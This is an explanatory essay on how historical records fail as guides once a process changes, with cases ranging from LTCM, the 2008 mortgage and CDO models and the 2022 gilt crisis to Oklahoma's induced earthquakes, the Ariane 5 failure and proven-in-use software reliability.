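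The Working Group found that LTCM had diversified across countries but not across strategies, since it was betting almost everywhere that spreads would narrow. On this view, the positions always had something in common, but it didn't show up in five calm years of returns. With 60 monthly returns, an estimate of a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.13, so sampling error would almost never make a steady correlation of 0.7 look like 0.1. Either the process had changed or the five years didn't include a period when the positions moved together.

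A longer history would have helped with the second problem, because it would have included the crash of 1987 and shown how differently markets behave when investors are afraid. But it would not have included a market in which so many indebted firms held these trades, because there had never been one. Jorion and MacKenzie are probably each right about part of the loss, but no one can tell from prices alone how large each part was.

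### Did value-at-risk limits force the selling?

MacKenzie had suggested in *Fear in the Markets*, an earlier essay in the London Review of Books, that risk models made the crisis worse. Banks often limit each trading desk's value at risk. When prices become more volatile, the value at risk of an unchanged position rises. If it passes the limit, the desk has to sell, which moves prices further and pushes other desks over their limits.

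Critics made a similar charge against a rule that took effect in January 1998, which let commercial banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate their required capital. Jorion (2002), in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, replies that this rule worked far too slowly to cause a panic. The capital requirement was normally three times the average value at risk over the previous 60 trading days, and the models had to use at least a year of data. For a fixed holding of American shares, he calculates that the requirement peaked at the end of November 1998, after the crisis was over. Overriding the averaging would have taken a one-day market move of at least about 33 standard deviations. The rule did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds, and the commercial banks held much more capital than it required.

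He adds that such a spiral needs banks to hold similar positions. In a study of six American commercial banks between January 1998 and March 2000, daily trading results had an average correlation of only 0.12 between banks. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, gives the figure as 0.17 and notes that it doubled when the researchers used five-day periods. He also finds that eleven large banks' total capital requirement for trading risk rose by only 4.5% between June and September 1998.

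Jorion argues convincingly against blaming the capital rule, but his evidence on desk limits is weaker. A correlation averaged over 27 months could easily hide a few weeks in which banks all lost money together, just as LTCM's five-year average did. The 4.5% rise could also mean that volatility increased sharply while banks cut their positions. Jorion mentions this possibility, and his opponents say it happened.

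One trader told MacKenzie that some banks ordered desks to close positions when the desks hit their limits. Nobody has measured how much of the selling this caused. Selling could also have spread without such limits, because nervous managers, departing investors and lenders' demands for collateral lead traders to sell. Jorion points out that traders were selling into falling markets for those reasons long before value at risk existed.

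### The same mechanism in 2007 and 2022

In August 2007 the same thing happened to funds that used computer models to trade shares. They typically owned hundreds of shares and sold hundreds of others short, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple version of this strategy, which each day buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It lost 6.85% over 7, 8 and 9 August, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's returns, then gained 5.92% on 10 August.

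The overall market had barely moved on the first two of those days, and losses caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed by Friday. Khandani and Lo conclude that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and that similar funds had followed. Real funds, many of which used borrowed money, reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far, and those that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

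The evidence is indirect, since the funds did not publish their trades. A follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011), used transaction data to date the start of the selling earlier, to 1 August, with a longer wave on the morning of 6 August. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998. Between then and 2007, its average profit fell from 0.57% a day to 0.13% as more money went into such trades. The lower profit gave funds a reason to borrow more to keep up their returns.

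In September 2022 forced selling hit British government bonds, or gilts, which are among the safest assets a British pension fund can own. Many pension schemes held them through funds that used borrowed money. Suppose such a fund owns £300 million of gilts, financed by £100 million of capital and £200 million of debt. If gilts fall by 20%, its gilts are worth £240 million and its capital falls to £40 million. To get back to three pounds of gilts for every pound of capital, it has to sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it has left.

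On 23 September the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and gilt prices dropped. Funds sold gilts to meet their lenders' demands for collateral, and prices dropped further. The Bank of England later told Parliament that over four days the yield on 30-year gilts had risen more than twice as much as in any earlier four-day period in its data, which began in 2000. A historical simulation based on all 22 years would therefore have given a worst case less than half as bad as what happened. On 28 September the Bank began emergency purchases of gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day, although the government had not yet withdrawn any of the tax cuts. The purchases came to £19.3 billion by the middle of October.

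## Mortgage models and house prices before the 2008 crisis

Long-Term Capital Management's imitators changed the market that its risk model described. After 2000, American mortgage lenders changed their own market when they began to sell most of their riskier loans to investors and stopped making some of the checks that had kept defaults low. As a result, models fitted to older loans predicted too few defaults. Accounts of the 2008 crisis often don't distinguish this error from two others. Forecasters thought a nationwide fall in house prices very unlikely, and analysts who valued securities built from many pools of mortgages assumed that the pools would not fail at the same time. Older data would have corrected some of these errors and made others worse.

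### What lenders stopped checking

Securitization turns loans into securities that investors can trade. A lender sells a few thousand mortgages to an investment bank, which pools them and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. If a borrower stops paying, the investors bear the loss. In the American subprime market, which served people with poor credit histories, the share of new loans that were securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

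*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that selling loans to investors changed what lenders wanted to know about their borrowers. The paper distinguishes hard information, which an outsider can check, from soft information, which a loan officer may learn but cannot prove. Hard information includes the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information might be that the applicant's employer is about to cut jobs, or that the appraiser has overvalued the house.

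Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan, and ten of them would default. A loan officer who interviews everyone can spot eight of the ten. A lender that keeps its loans will pay for the interviews and reject those eight, and about 2% of its 92 borrowers will default. A lender that sells its loans gets the same price for every borrower with that score, so it has no financial reason to interview them. It lends to all 100, and 10% default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict a 2% default rate for both lenders.

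This can happen even when investors aren't fooled. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors know that the lender has stopped interviewing and pay less for the loans. The lender still has no reason to resume interviews, because it couldn't prove to investors that it had done so.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized economists for using past relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new government policies. He argued that those relationships depended on how people had behaved under the old policies, and that people would behave differently under new ones. His argument is known as the Lucas critique. Applied to mortgages, it means that the link between a credit score and the chance of default depended on how lenders chose among the people with that score.

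In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. When investors set prices by credit scores, lenders had a reason to look for borrowers with good scores, whether or not those borrowers were likely to repay. The average score of subprime borrowers in the data rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues quote analysts at a large bank who took rising scores as a sign that the loans were getting safer.

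### A default model and its errors

If lenders use soft information, borrowers with the same score will often pay different interest rates. In 1997 credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where a loan officer's judgement should matter most.

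To see what this did to forecasts, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, when about 35% of subprime loans were going into securities. The model turns a weighted sum of facts about a loan into a probability of default. The facts included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of mortgage and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then kept the weights fixed and predicted how many of the loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

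The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and its errors grew as securitization spread. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios.

Refitting the model each year would have improved the forecasts, and also knowing future house prices would have improved them further. The table shows how far defaults exceeded the predictions on average, in percentage points.

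| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted to all earlier years | Refitted model with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

For the last column, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan. They conclude that about half of the refitted model's error remains (59% for the 2005 loans and 40% for the 2006 loans). This test favors the model because it uses information nobody had in 2006, including how loans from 2005 would perform over two years and where house prices would be in 2008.

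Loans from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence that lenders had changed, because national house prices rose in the two years after each loan was made. The model still underpredicted their defaults, and adding house prices to it made little difference. From 2003 on, its errors were also much larger for loans with little or no documentation than for fully documented ones. Both kinds of loan were common in the same neighbourhoods, so local house prices can't easily explain the gap.

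As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues also repeated the exercise for 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still low and their theory predicts no effect. They used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999, and loans from 1997 to 1999 to predict defaults on those from 2000. The average error was not significantly different from zero. For fully documented loans, it was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000.

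These figures all come from the 2009 draft. The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, keeps the main finding that a model fitted to data from the period of low securitization underpredicts later defaults, especially where soft information matters. It puts more emphasis on lenders' incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics they report to investors, even if the borrower looks bad on unreported ones. It also finds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

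### Was securitization the cause?

Default models have also failed in years when hardly any lenders were selling loans in this way. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including safe ones. They tested logistic regression and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Both methods became much less accurate on loans from years outside the data used to fit them, even after 2008, when the private market for mortgage securities had almost disappeared.

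Kiefer and Mayock suggest that the risk indicated by a borrower's characteristics changes with the economy. For example, a large loan relative to the house's value is much riskier if house prices are about to fall than if they are about to rise. Fitting the models to loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little to stabilize the random forest.

Their results weaken the placebo test, which covers only two years and forecasts only one year ahead. A model that passed in calm conditions might still have failed later, regardless of what lenders did. But their results don't explain why the 1997–2000 model failed on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising, or why it did worst on loans with the least documentation. *Liar's Loan*, a study of one lender's mortgages, supports the idea that unrecorded differences between borrowers mattered.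 It attributes the gap in late payments between fully and poorly documented loans to such differences, and estimates that false statements of income could account for about half of the gap.

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) rejects the popular story that mortgage insiders used securitization to cheat investors. American lenders had been making mortgages for sale since at least the 1950s, and the specialist companies that did so had nearly 60% of the market by 1995. Sellers of mortgage securities told investors which loans lacked documents. Insiders also lost heavily. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 had owned companies that made subprime loans.

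This is a good reply to the claim that sellers deceived buyers, but Rajan and colleagues don't make that claim. The long history of selling mortgages is also weak evidence against their theory, because the share of subprime loans that lenders sold changed after 2000. The insiders' losses are stronger evidence against it, because a bank that stood to lose billions on subprime loans still had a reason to check its borrowers, unless the people making the loans didn't share in the losses.

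### The odds that analysts gave a fall in house prices

The main rival explanation is that house prices fell and hardly anyone had expected it. An owner who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt. If it is worth less, foreclosure may be the only way out. Gerardi and colleagues therefore split the rise in foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

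Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. The first factor on the right is how sensitive foreclosures are to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. Investors could have been wrong about either.

Analysts had little data for estimating how sensitive mortgage losses were to house prices, because the databases most of them used went back only to about 1998 and contained no long fall in prices. In June 2005, analysts at one bank refused to project losses for house-price growth below 2.5% a year because they had nothing to base the projections on.

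The databases counted each loan separately, which also made borrowers look safer than they were. If a struggling borrower refinanced three times and then defaulted, the data would show three successes and one failure, although the borrower had lost the home. Such refinancing was common during the boom because rising house prices made lenders willing to refinance borrowers in trouble.

Most analysts found ways around these problems; those at JPMorgan, for example, compared cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen only 6% since borrowers took out their loans, 20% of borrowers were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 87%, only 2% were. Gerardi and colleagues later extrapolated this pattern to a 20% fall in prices, roughly what had happened by May 2008, and got a delinquency rate of 35%, compared with an actual rate of 37%.

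In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published loss estimates for a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios. Foote and colleagues give the estimated loss and probability for each scenario.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Share of the pool lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
| No name | Up 8% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 1–6% |
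| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

In the meltdown scenario used by Lehman's analysts, house prices fell by a total of about 14%. Actual prices fell slightly faster, and in 2012 the forecast for losses on such mortgage pools was about 22%. The analysts had understood how large the losses from a fall in prices would be. But the average of their scenarios was a price rise of about 5% in the first year, and they gave an 80% probability to growth of 5% or more.

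The rating agency Standard & Poor's underestimated how sensitive mortgage losses were to house prices. In September 2005 it modeled a scenario in which prices fell 30% for half the homes in a pool and 10% for the other half, and predicted losses of only 5.8% and no downgrades of any investment-grade security. Analysts at a large bank ran the same scenario and published a loss more than twice as large. They too remained optimistic, because they didn't expect prices to fall.

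In December 2005 the same bank called the risk of a national decline "remote" and pointed out that prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1992, a record of only about 13 years. Laplace's rule would put the chance of a fall in the next year at 1/15, or nearly 7%, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 23%. Even these figures are too precise, because house prices tend to rise or fall for several years in a row, so 13 years contain far fewer than 13 independent trials.

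Analysts were also slow to change their minds once prices were falling. JPMorgan reported signs of stabilization in its updates for December 2006 and January, February and March 2007. Its September update was titled "Near bottom on HPA" (house-price appreciation), and the title of its November update began with "UGLY!"

### What an ordinary forecast would have shown

Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, argues that standard methods and public data were enough to warn banks. He imagines a risk manager in mid-2005 who uses a first-order autoregression, one of the simplest forecasting models. It assumes that this quarter's house-price growth equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of last quarter's growth, plus a random shock. He uses the model to simulate 100,000 possible price paths up to the third quarter of 2008.

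Estimates of how far house prices could fall depended on how far back the data went. With the Case-Shiller index, which began in 1987, even the worst 0.1% of price paths showed little more than a pause in growth. With an inflation-adjusted government index that began in 1975, the worst 1% of paths ended below the level that prices actually reached, so the estimated probability of prices falling that low was more than 1%.

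The main difference is in ρ, which was 0.918 for the shorter record and 0.527 for the longer one. If prices are growing faster than average, the first value implies that 71% of the excess growth will remain a year later (0.918⁴), while the second implies that only 8% will. Fitting a model to the long boom therefore produced forecasts in which booms lasted.

Löffler thinks a careful risk manager would have distrusted the shorter record because a standard statistical test could not rule out that its growth rates would drift without limit, which makes no economic sense for house prices. The test did rule this out on the longer record. The point is fair but easier to see in hindsight. With only 18 years of data, such a test often fails to rule anything out, and many analysts would have stayed with the better-known index.

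His result holds up under several other choices. A more elaborate model, which fitted the data better, gave much worse scenarios. With prices not adjusted for inflation, the worst 1% of paths were just 0.3% above the actual outcome. However, the comparison stops in the third quarter of 2008, and prices kept falling after that.

Banks say they prepare for events with a probability well below 1%. The Basel II international capital rules were based on losses that should occur with a probability of 0.1% a year. The mortgage company Fannie Mae aimed for an AA credit rating, which meant a chance of failure below 0.1% over three years. Its stress test assumed an immediate 5% fall in house prices followed by a return to normal growth. Löffler estimated that, after three years, this was milder than a scenario with a 3% probability.

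Lehman's table supports Löffler's case. Its analysts gave the meltdown a probability of 5%, well above the 1% that Löffler gets from past prices, and their report expected it to cause heavy losses on all but the highest-rated securities. About 0.6% of A-rated companies had defaulted within five years, so by Lehman's numbers, A-rated securities were several times riskier than their rating implied. The analysts were too optimistic, but a bank that took their estimate seriously would still have held much more capital against these securities.

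### How pooling magnified the errors

Investment banks divided the claims on each mortgage pool into tranches, or layers, and the lowest tranche took the first losses. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) describes how this makes many of the tranches far safer than the average loan in the pool. In a typical subprime deal, the lower tranches could absorb losses of 20% before the AAA tranche lost anything. If lenders recovered half of what they were owed on each foreclosed home, 40% of borrowers could lose their homes before that happened.

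The protection depends on the loans not all defaulting together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans with an average default rate of 5%, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 4 in 100,000.

Now suppose there is a 4% chance that house prices fall, and that the default rate is 30% if they do and about 4% if they don't. The average default rate is still 5%, but the chance that more than 15 loans default is about 4%, because almost every fall in prices produces that many defaults. The senior tranche is about a thousand times riskier than before. Yet the correlation between the defaults of any two loans is only about 0.05, which an analyst could easily mistake for zero.

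A short record would probably not reveal the danger. If prices have a 1-in-25 chance of falling in any year, there is a 72% chance (0.96⁸) that they never fall during an eight-year record, such as 1998 to 2005. Defaults in those years would run at about 4% and look independent.

Coval and colleagues emphasize that tranches magnify errors in estimating how often loans will default and how closely their defaults will be linked. Making new securities out of the tranches, as investment banks did with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), makes the effect much stronger. A typical mortgage CDO held 90 to 100 of the lower tranches from different pools, most of them rated BBB, and was itself divided into tranches, the highest of which were rated AAA.

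Their paper is the basis for an example in Robert Pozen's book *Too Big to Save* that Waldmann discusses in *Find the Mistake*. A tranche fails if ten or more of 100 independent mortgages default. With a 5% default rate, it fails 2.8% of the time. Suppose a CDO holds 100 such tranches from separate pools, and its own senior tranche fails only if ten or more of them fail. That senior tranche then fails about 0.05% of the time. If the mortgage default rate is actually 6%, each original tranche fails 7.8% of the time and the CDO's senior tranche fails 25% of the time. An error of one percentage point makes the CDO's senior tranche about 450 times more likely to fail, even though the mortgage defaults are still independent.

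Overlooking a common cause is worse. In the earlier example, each pool's senior tranche fails 4% of the time. Suppose a CDO holds 100 of these tranches and its senior investors lose money if more than 15 fail. An analyst who knows the 4% figure but treats the failures as independent will estimate the chance of such a loss at about 2 in a million. The actual chance is 4 in 100, because the same fall in house prices makes nearly all the tranches fail together.

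Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage securities issued in 2006, even though in some deals 70% of the subprime loans ended in foreclosure. Investors lost money on about 90% of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs from the same year. According to *Anticipating market model failure*, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. But a downgrade means that the risk of loss has risen, and most investors in those securities got their money back.

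Foote and colleagues trace the difference to the methods of two groups of analysts. Those who studied mortgage pools modelled individual loans, so they could simulate a 10% fall in the value of every house and see owners across the country getting into trouble together. The CDO analysts worked separately, using methods from corporate bond analysis. They estimated correlations from past market data, such as the prices of insurance against the default of BBB tranches, and these correlations were low because house prices had not fallen nationwide during the period the data covered.

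In 2005, mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches. UBS was then issuing and buying CDOs made of such tranches. Foote and colleagues don't know why the warning never reached the CDO desk, but suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened to them.

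### How much had really changed?

The errors that Rajan and colleagues report for loans made in 2006 can be roughly divided by cause. The original model was wrong by 25.5 points. Refitting it to newer loans removes 10.4 of these, using actual house prices removes another 9.0, and 6.1 remain. If changes in lending caused both the 10.4 and the 6.1, they would account for about two-thirds of the error. This is an upper limit, because the newer data also included how loans from 2005 fared once prices began to fall, and part of the remainder may come from a poor model of how defaults rise as owners' equity disappears. Gerardi and colleagues say that no research has separated this modeling error from a hidden decline in lending standards.

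It is also unclear whether to count the movement in house prices as process change. *Household Debt and Defaults from 2000 to 2010* argues that prices rose so far partly because credit had become easier to get. On this view, the change in lending helped to create the boom and therefore the fall, so some of the 9.0 points are process change too. Foote and colleagues think the influence ran the other way, and that lenders offered easy credit because they expected prices to keep rising. Both can be true, since lenders who expect prices to rise can push them up further by lending more.

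Anyone could see how far house prices had risen, whatever the cause. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities, although he had never traded mortgages before. His fund calculated that, after inflation, house prices rose 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. It concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend. (Those growth rates alone imply a fall of about 24%.) One investor's success doesn't show that the crash was obvious, and academic economists were still arguing in 2005 about whether houses were overpriced. But the fund's calculation needed no special data, and it was enough to show that a large fall was a serious possibility.

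Neglect was the largest cause of the CDO losses. Loan models in the same banks already showed that a national fall in prices would hit every pool together, so nobody had to discover a new process to see the risk. Changes in lending are a weaker excuse because rating agencies were slow to respond once the changes were visible. The share of poorly documented loans in the data rose from about 25% in 1997 to about 45% in 2006, but Standard & Poor's waited until November 2007 to raise its predicted defaults on undocumented loans by about 60%. Rajan and colleagues also find that the protection given to AAA tranches in 2005 and 2006 had little relation to how much a default model underestimated each pool's risk.

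A longer record helped Löffler with house prices, but Rajan and colleagues warn that adding older loans can make a default model worse by mixing different kinds of lending. Gerardi and colleagues found an example in Massachusetts, where they had records of home ownership going back to 1990. They fitted one model to the years 1990 to 2004, which included a severe fall in prices, and another to 2000 to 2004, which did not. They then gave both models the actual house prices up to 2007. For people who bought homes with subprime loans in 2005, the model fitted to the longer record accounted for only a third of the foreclosures, and the other model accounted for 63%. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, and the subprime buyers in the longer record had defaulted less often than later buyers would. A bank that wanted to estimate its losses in 2005 therefore needed old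 data on house prices and recent data on borrowers.

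## New causes and new operating conditions in earthquakes and reused software

In the financial cases, people changed the underlying process through their dealings with one another, by copying trades, skipping checks or ending a policy. A record can also stop applying when nobody's expectations are involved. In Oklahoma, oil and gas companies created a new cause of slip on old geological faults. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, software with a failure-free record on an older rocket had to handle speeds that the older rocket never reached. Engineers have also worked out how much a failure-free record can prove, and how much of that evidence still applies after a change.

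### Oklahoma's new earthquakes

Between 1973 and 2008, the central and eastern United States averaged 25 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, which is large enough for many people to feel. The United States Geological Survey, or USGS, counted at least 58 in every year from 2009 and 1,010 in 2015. By 2019 the number had fallen to 130, still about five times the old average. Most of the increase was in Oklahoma, which went from one or two such earthquakes a year to 903 in 2015, according to Live Science's *Oklahoma Suffers Its 2,724th Earthquake Since 2010*.

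Chance can't explain the increase in Oklahoma's earthquakes. If earthquakes were independent and still averaged 25 a year, the probability of 58 or more in one year would be about one in 80 million. Aftershocks come in clusters, so the true probability is higher, but the high counts continued for years. In 2015 the Oklahoma Geological Survey concluded that the earthquakes were "very unlikely to represent a naturally occurring process", according to *Oklahoma's Induced Seismicity*.

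The main cause was wastewater disposal. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, wells in Oklahoma bring up a lot of water with the oil and gas. Companies separate this water and pump it into disposal wells, often into deeper rock than it came from. The extra pressure spreads through the rock and can reach faults miles away.

A fault stays still as long as friction can resist the stress pushing its two sides past each other. Friction depends on how hard the sides press together, and water under pressure inside the fault pushes them apart. In the standard formula, the fault slips when

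τ > μ(σ − p)

Here τ is the stress along the fault, μ is the coefficient of friction, σ is the stress pressing the sides together and p is the water pressure. Suppose μ is 0.6, σ is 60 megapascals and p is 25. The fault can resist 0.6 × (60 − 25) = 21 megapascals, so it holds against a natural stress of 20.5. If injection raises p to 26, the fault can resist only 20.4, and it slips. The old earthquake counts were recorded before injection, when natural stress had to overcome friction without the added water pressure.

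More small earthquakes also mean more large ones. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more are about a hundred times rarer than those of magnitude 3 or more. At Oklahoma's old rate of one or two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year, the state should have had one of magnitude 5 or more about once every 67 years. It had three in 2016, including one of magnitude 5.8 near Pawnee, the largest that wastewater disposal is known to have caused.

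### Fifty-year maps and one-year forecasts

By 2013 the USGS had raised its hazard rating for central Oklahoma, and towns were having to reconsider their building codes, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Quakes Continue As Researchers Study Unnatural Tremors For Disposal Well Links* (2013). But the national hazard maps used for building codes estimate shaking over 50 years, and nobody knew how long companies would go on injecting. If they stopped after five years, builders using a map based on recent earthquakes would pay for decades to guard against a past danger, but a map based on the old rate would leave out the current one. In its 2014 national maps, the agency left out earthquakes it thought were induced, meaning caused by human activity.

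To estimate the current danger, the agency published a separate one-year forecast in March 2016 that included induced earthquakes, followed by forecasts for 2017 and 2018. These forecasts assumed that recent earthquake rates would continue for another year. That is still an assumption of stationarity, but a much weaker one than assuming constant rates for 50 years.

The first forecast predicted locations well in Oklahoma, where all three earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 2016 struck inside the area of highest hazard. But it also marked parts of north Texas and north Arkansas as dangerous, and neither area had an earthquake of magnitude 2.7 or greater that year.

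Low oil prices and limits set by state regulators then reduced injection, and forecasts based on recent counts lagged behind the decline. USGS totals fell from 1,010 earthquakes in 2015 to 130 in 2019, an average of 40% a year, so a forecast that repeated the previous year's count would typically have been about two-thirds too high. A forecast that used the old average of 25 would have been too low by a factor of 40 in 2015. Forecasts based on recent counts would also have lagged behind the earlier increase, but their errors in both periods would have been much smaller than those of forecasts based on the long record. Forecasters could do better still by tracking how much water companies inject, because injection causes the earthquakes. They would still have to allow for a delay, since pressure continues to spread underground after pumping stops.

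### The first flight of Ariane 5

Ariane 5 was a new European rocket that reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 to measure its orientation and movement. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in that unit.

Before launch, part of the software aligned the unit by working out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although its results meant nothing once the rocket was moving. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence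 and didn't need it. The board presumed that the engineers kept it anyway because they saw no reason to change software that worked well.

The alignment software calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767, so a larger number would cause an error. The designers had found seven variables with this problem. They protected only four, because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity and thought the other three could never get too large. They were right about horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built it up five times as fast.

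About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number passed the limit in the backup unit, which shut down, as its specification required after any error. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

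The backup unit was meant to protect the rocket from random hardware faults, but it did not protect against a design error that both units shared. Similarly, owning many mortgage pools gave no protection from a national fall in house prices.

Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to replace the real units with software models in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in relying on the unit's earlier use on Ariane 4. It found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. After the accident, simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced it.

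Ariane 4 flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, assume that the component worked on every flight, since the rocket's three losses had other causes. Even the full record, which includes flights after June 1996, gives a rule-of-three upper bound of 2.6% on the chance of failure per flight. On Ariane 5's trajectory, that chance was close to 100%. Another thousand Ariane 4 flights would have lowered the bound to about 0.3% without revealing the danger, because Ariane 4 could not gain speed quickly enough to trigger the failure.

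### What failure-free operation can prove

A clean record proves surprisingly little even when nothing changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. Like Laplace, they begin by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, low rates are more probable than high ones, with a probability density of t₀e^(−λt₀). At a given rate, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all rates gives

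P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The chance is 99% for another 10 hours and 9% for another 10,000.

The exact odds depend on the starting belief, which Littlewood and Strigini call rather unrealistic. If it instead favours low failure rates, with weights proportional to 1/√λ, their general formula raises the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure from 50% to 71%, which is still far from certain.

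Safety requirements are often far too strict for any test to verify. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With no other evidence, engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free operation, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion without failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

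Other evidence, such as careful development, can support a stronger claim, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that evidence. Suppose an engineer wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the engineer must already have put the chance at 46% before the test.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that the strongest claim engineers can justify depends on the system and the evidence. They rejected the conclusion, which some engineers had drawn from these results, that no one could ever justify a claim better than, say, one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible by then, but longer tests depend more heavily on whether the test equipment can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini still thought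 that some requirements were too strict to demonstrate before a system went into use.

Aircraft regulators can partly avoid the problem by extending their confidence in stages. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how flight tests might justify six months of service with a few aircraft, and how those six months might then justify another six with a larger fleet. Under the formula above, this doesn't make an eventual failure less likely. The chance of going from 1,000 clean hours to 10,000 without a failure is 10%, whether operators do it in one step or in 24 steps that each add 10% to the total. But with stages, fewer aircraft are flying if a fault appears early. The odds are also better if the software may have no dangerous faults, because the chance of survival is then at least the chance that it is fault-free.

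### When the program or its use changes

All of this assumes that the failure rate stays the same. A program fails on certain inputs, so its chance of failure is the probability that it receives one of them. Changing the program can change which inputs cause failure, and changing its use can change how often they occur. The inputs that caused failure were the same on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4, but their probability had risen from about zero to about one. A bound calculated from the old record therefore applies only to the old program in its old use.

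Engineers can build a margin of safety into a bridge, because a bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 49. Software often lacks this continuity. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it tends to fail on particular combinations of events, rather than when a measurable stress gets too high.

Fixing a known bug also changes the program, and the change may introduce a new fault of any severity. Engineers can become confident in the fix by running the new version for a long time, which means rebuilding much of the operating record.

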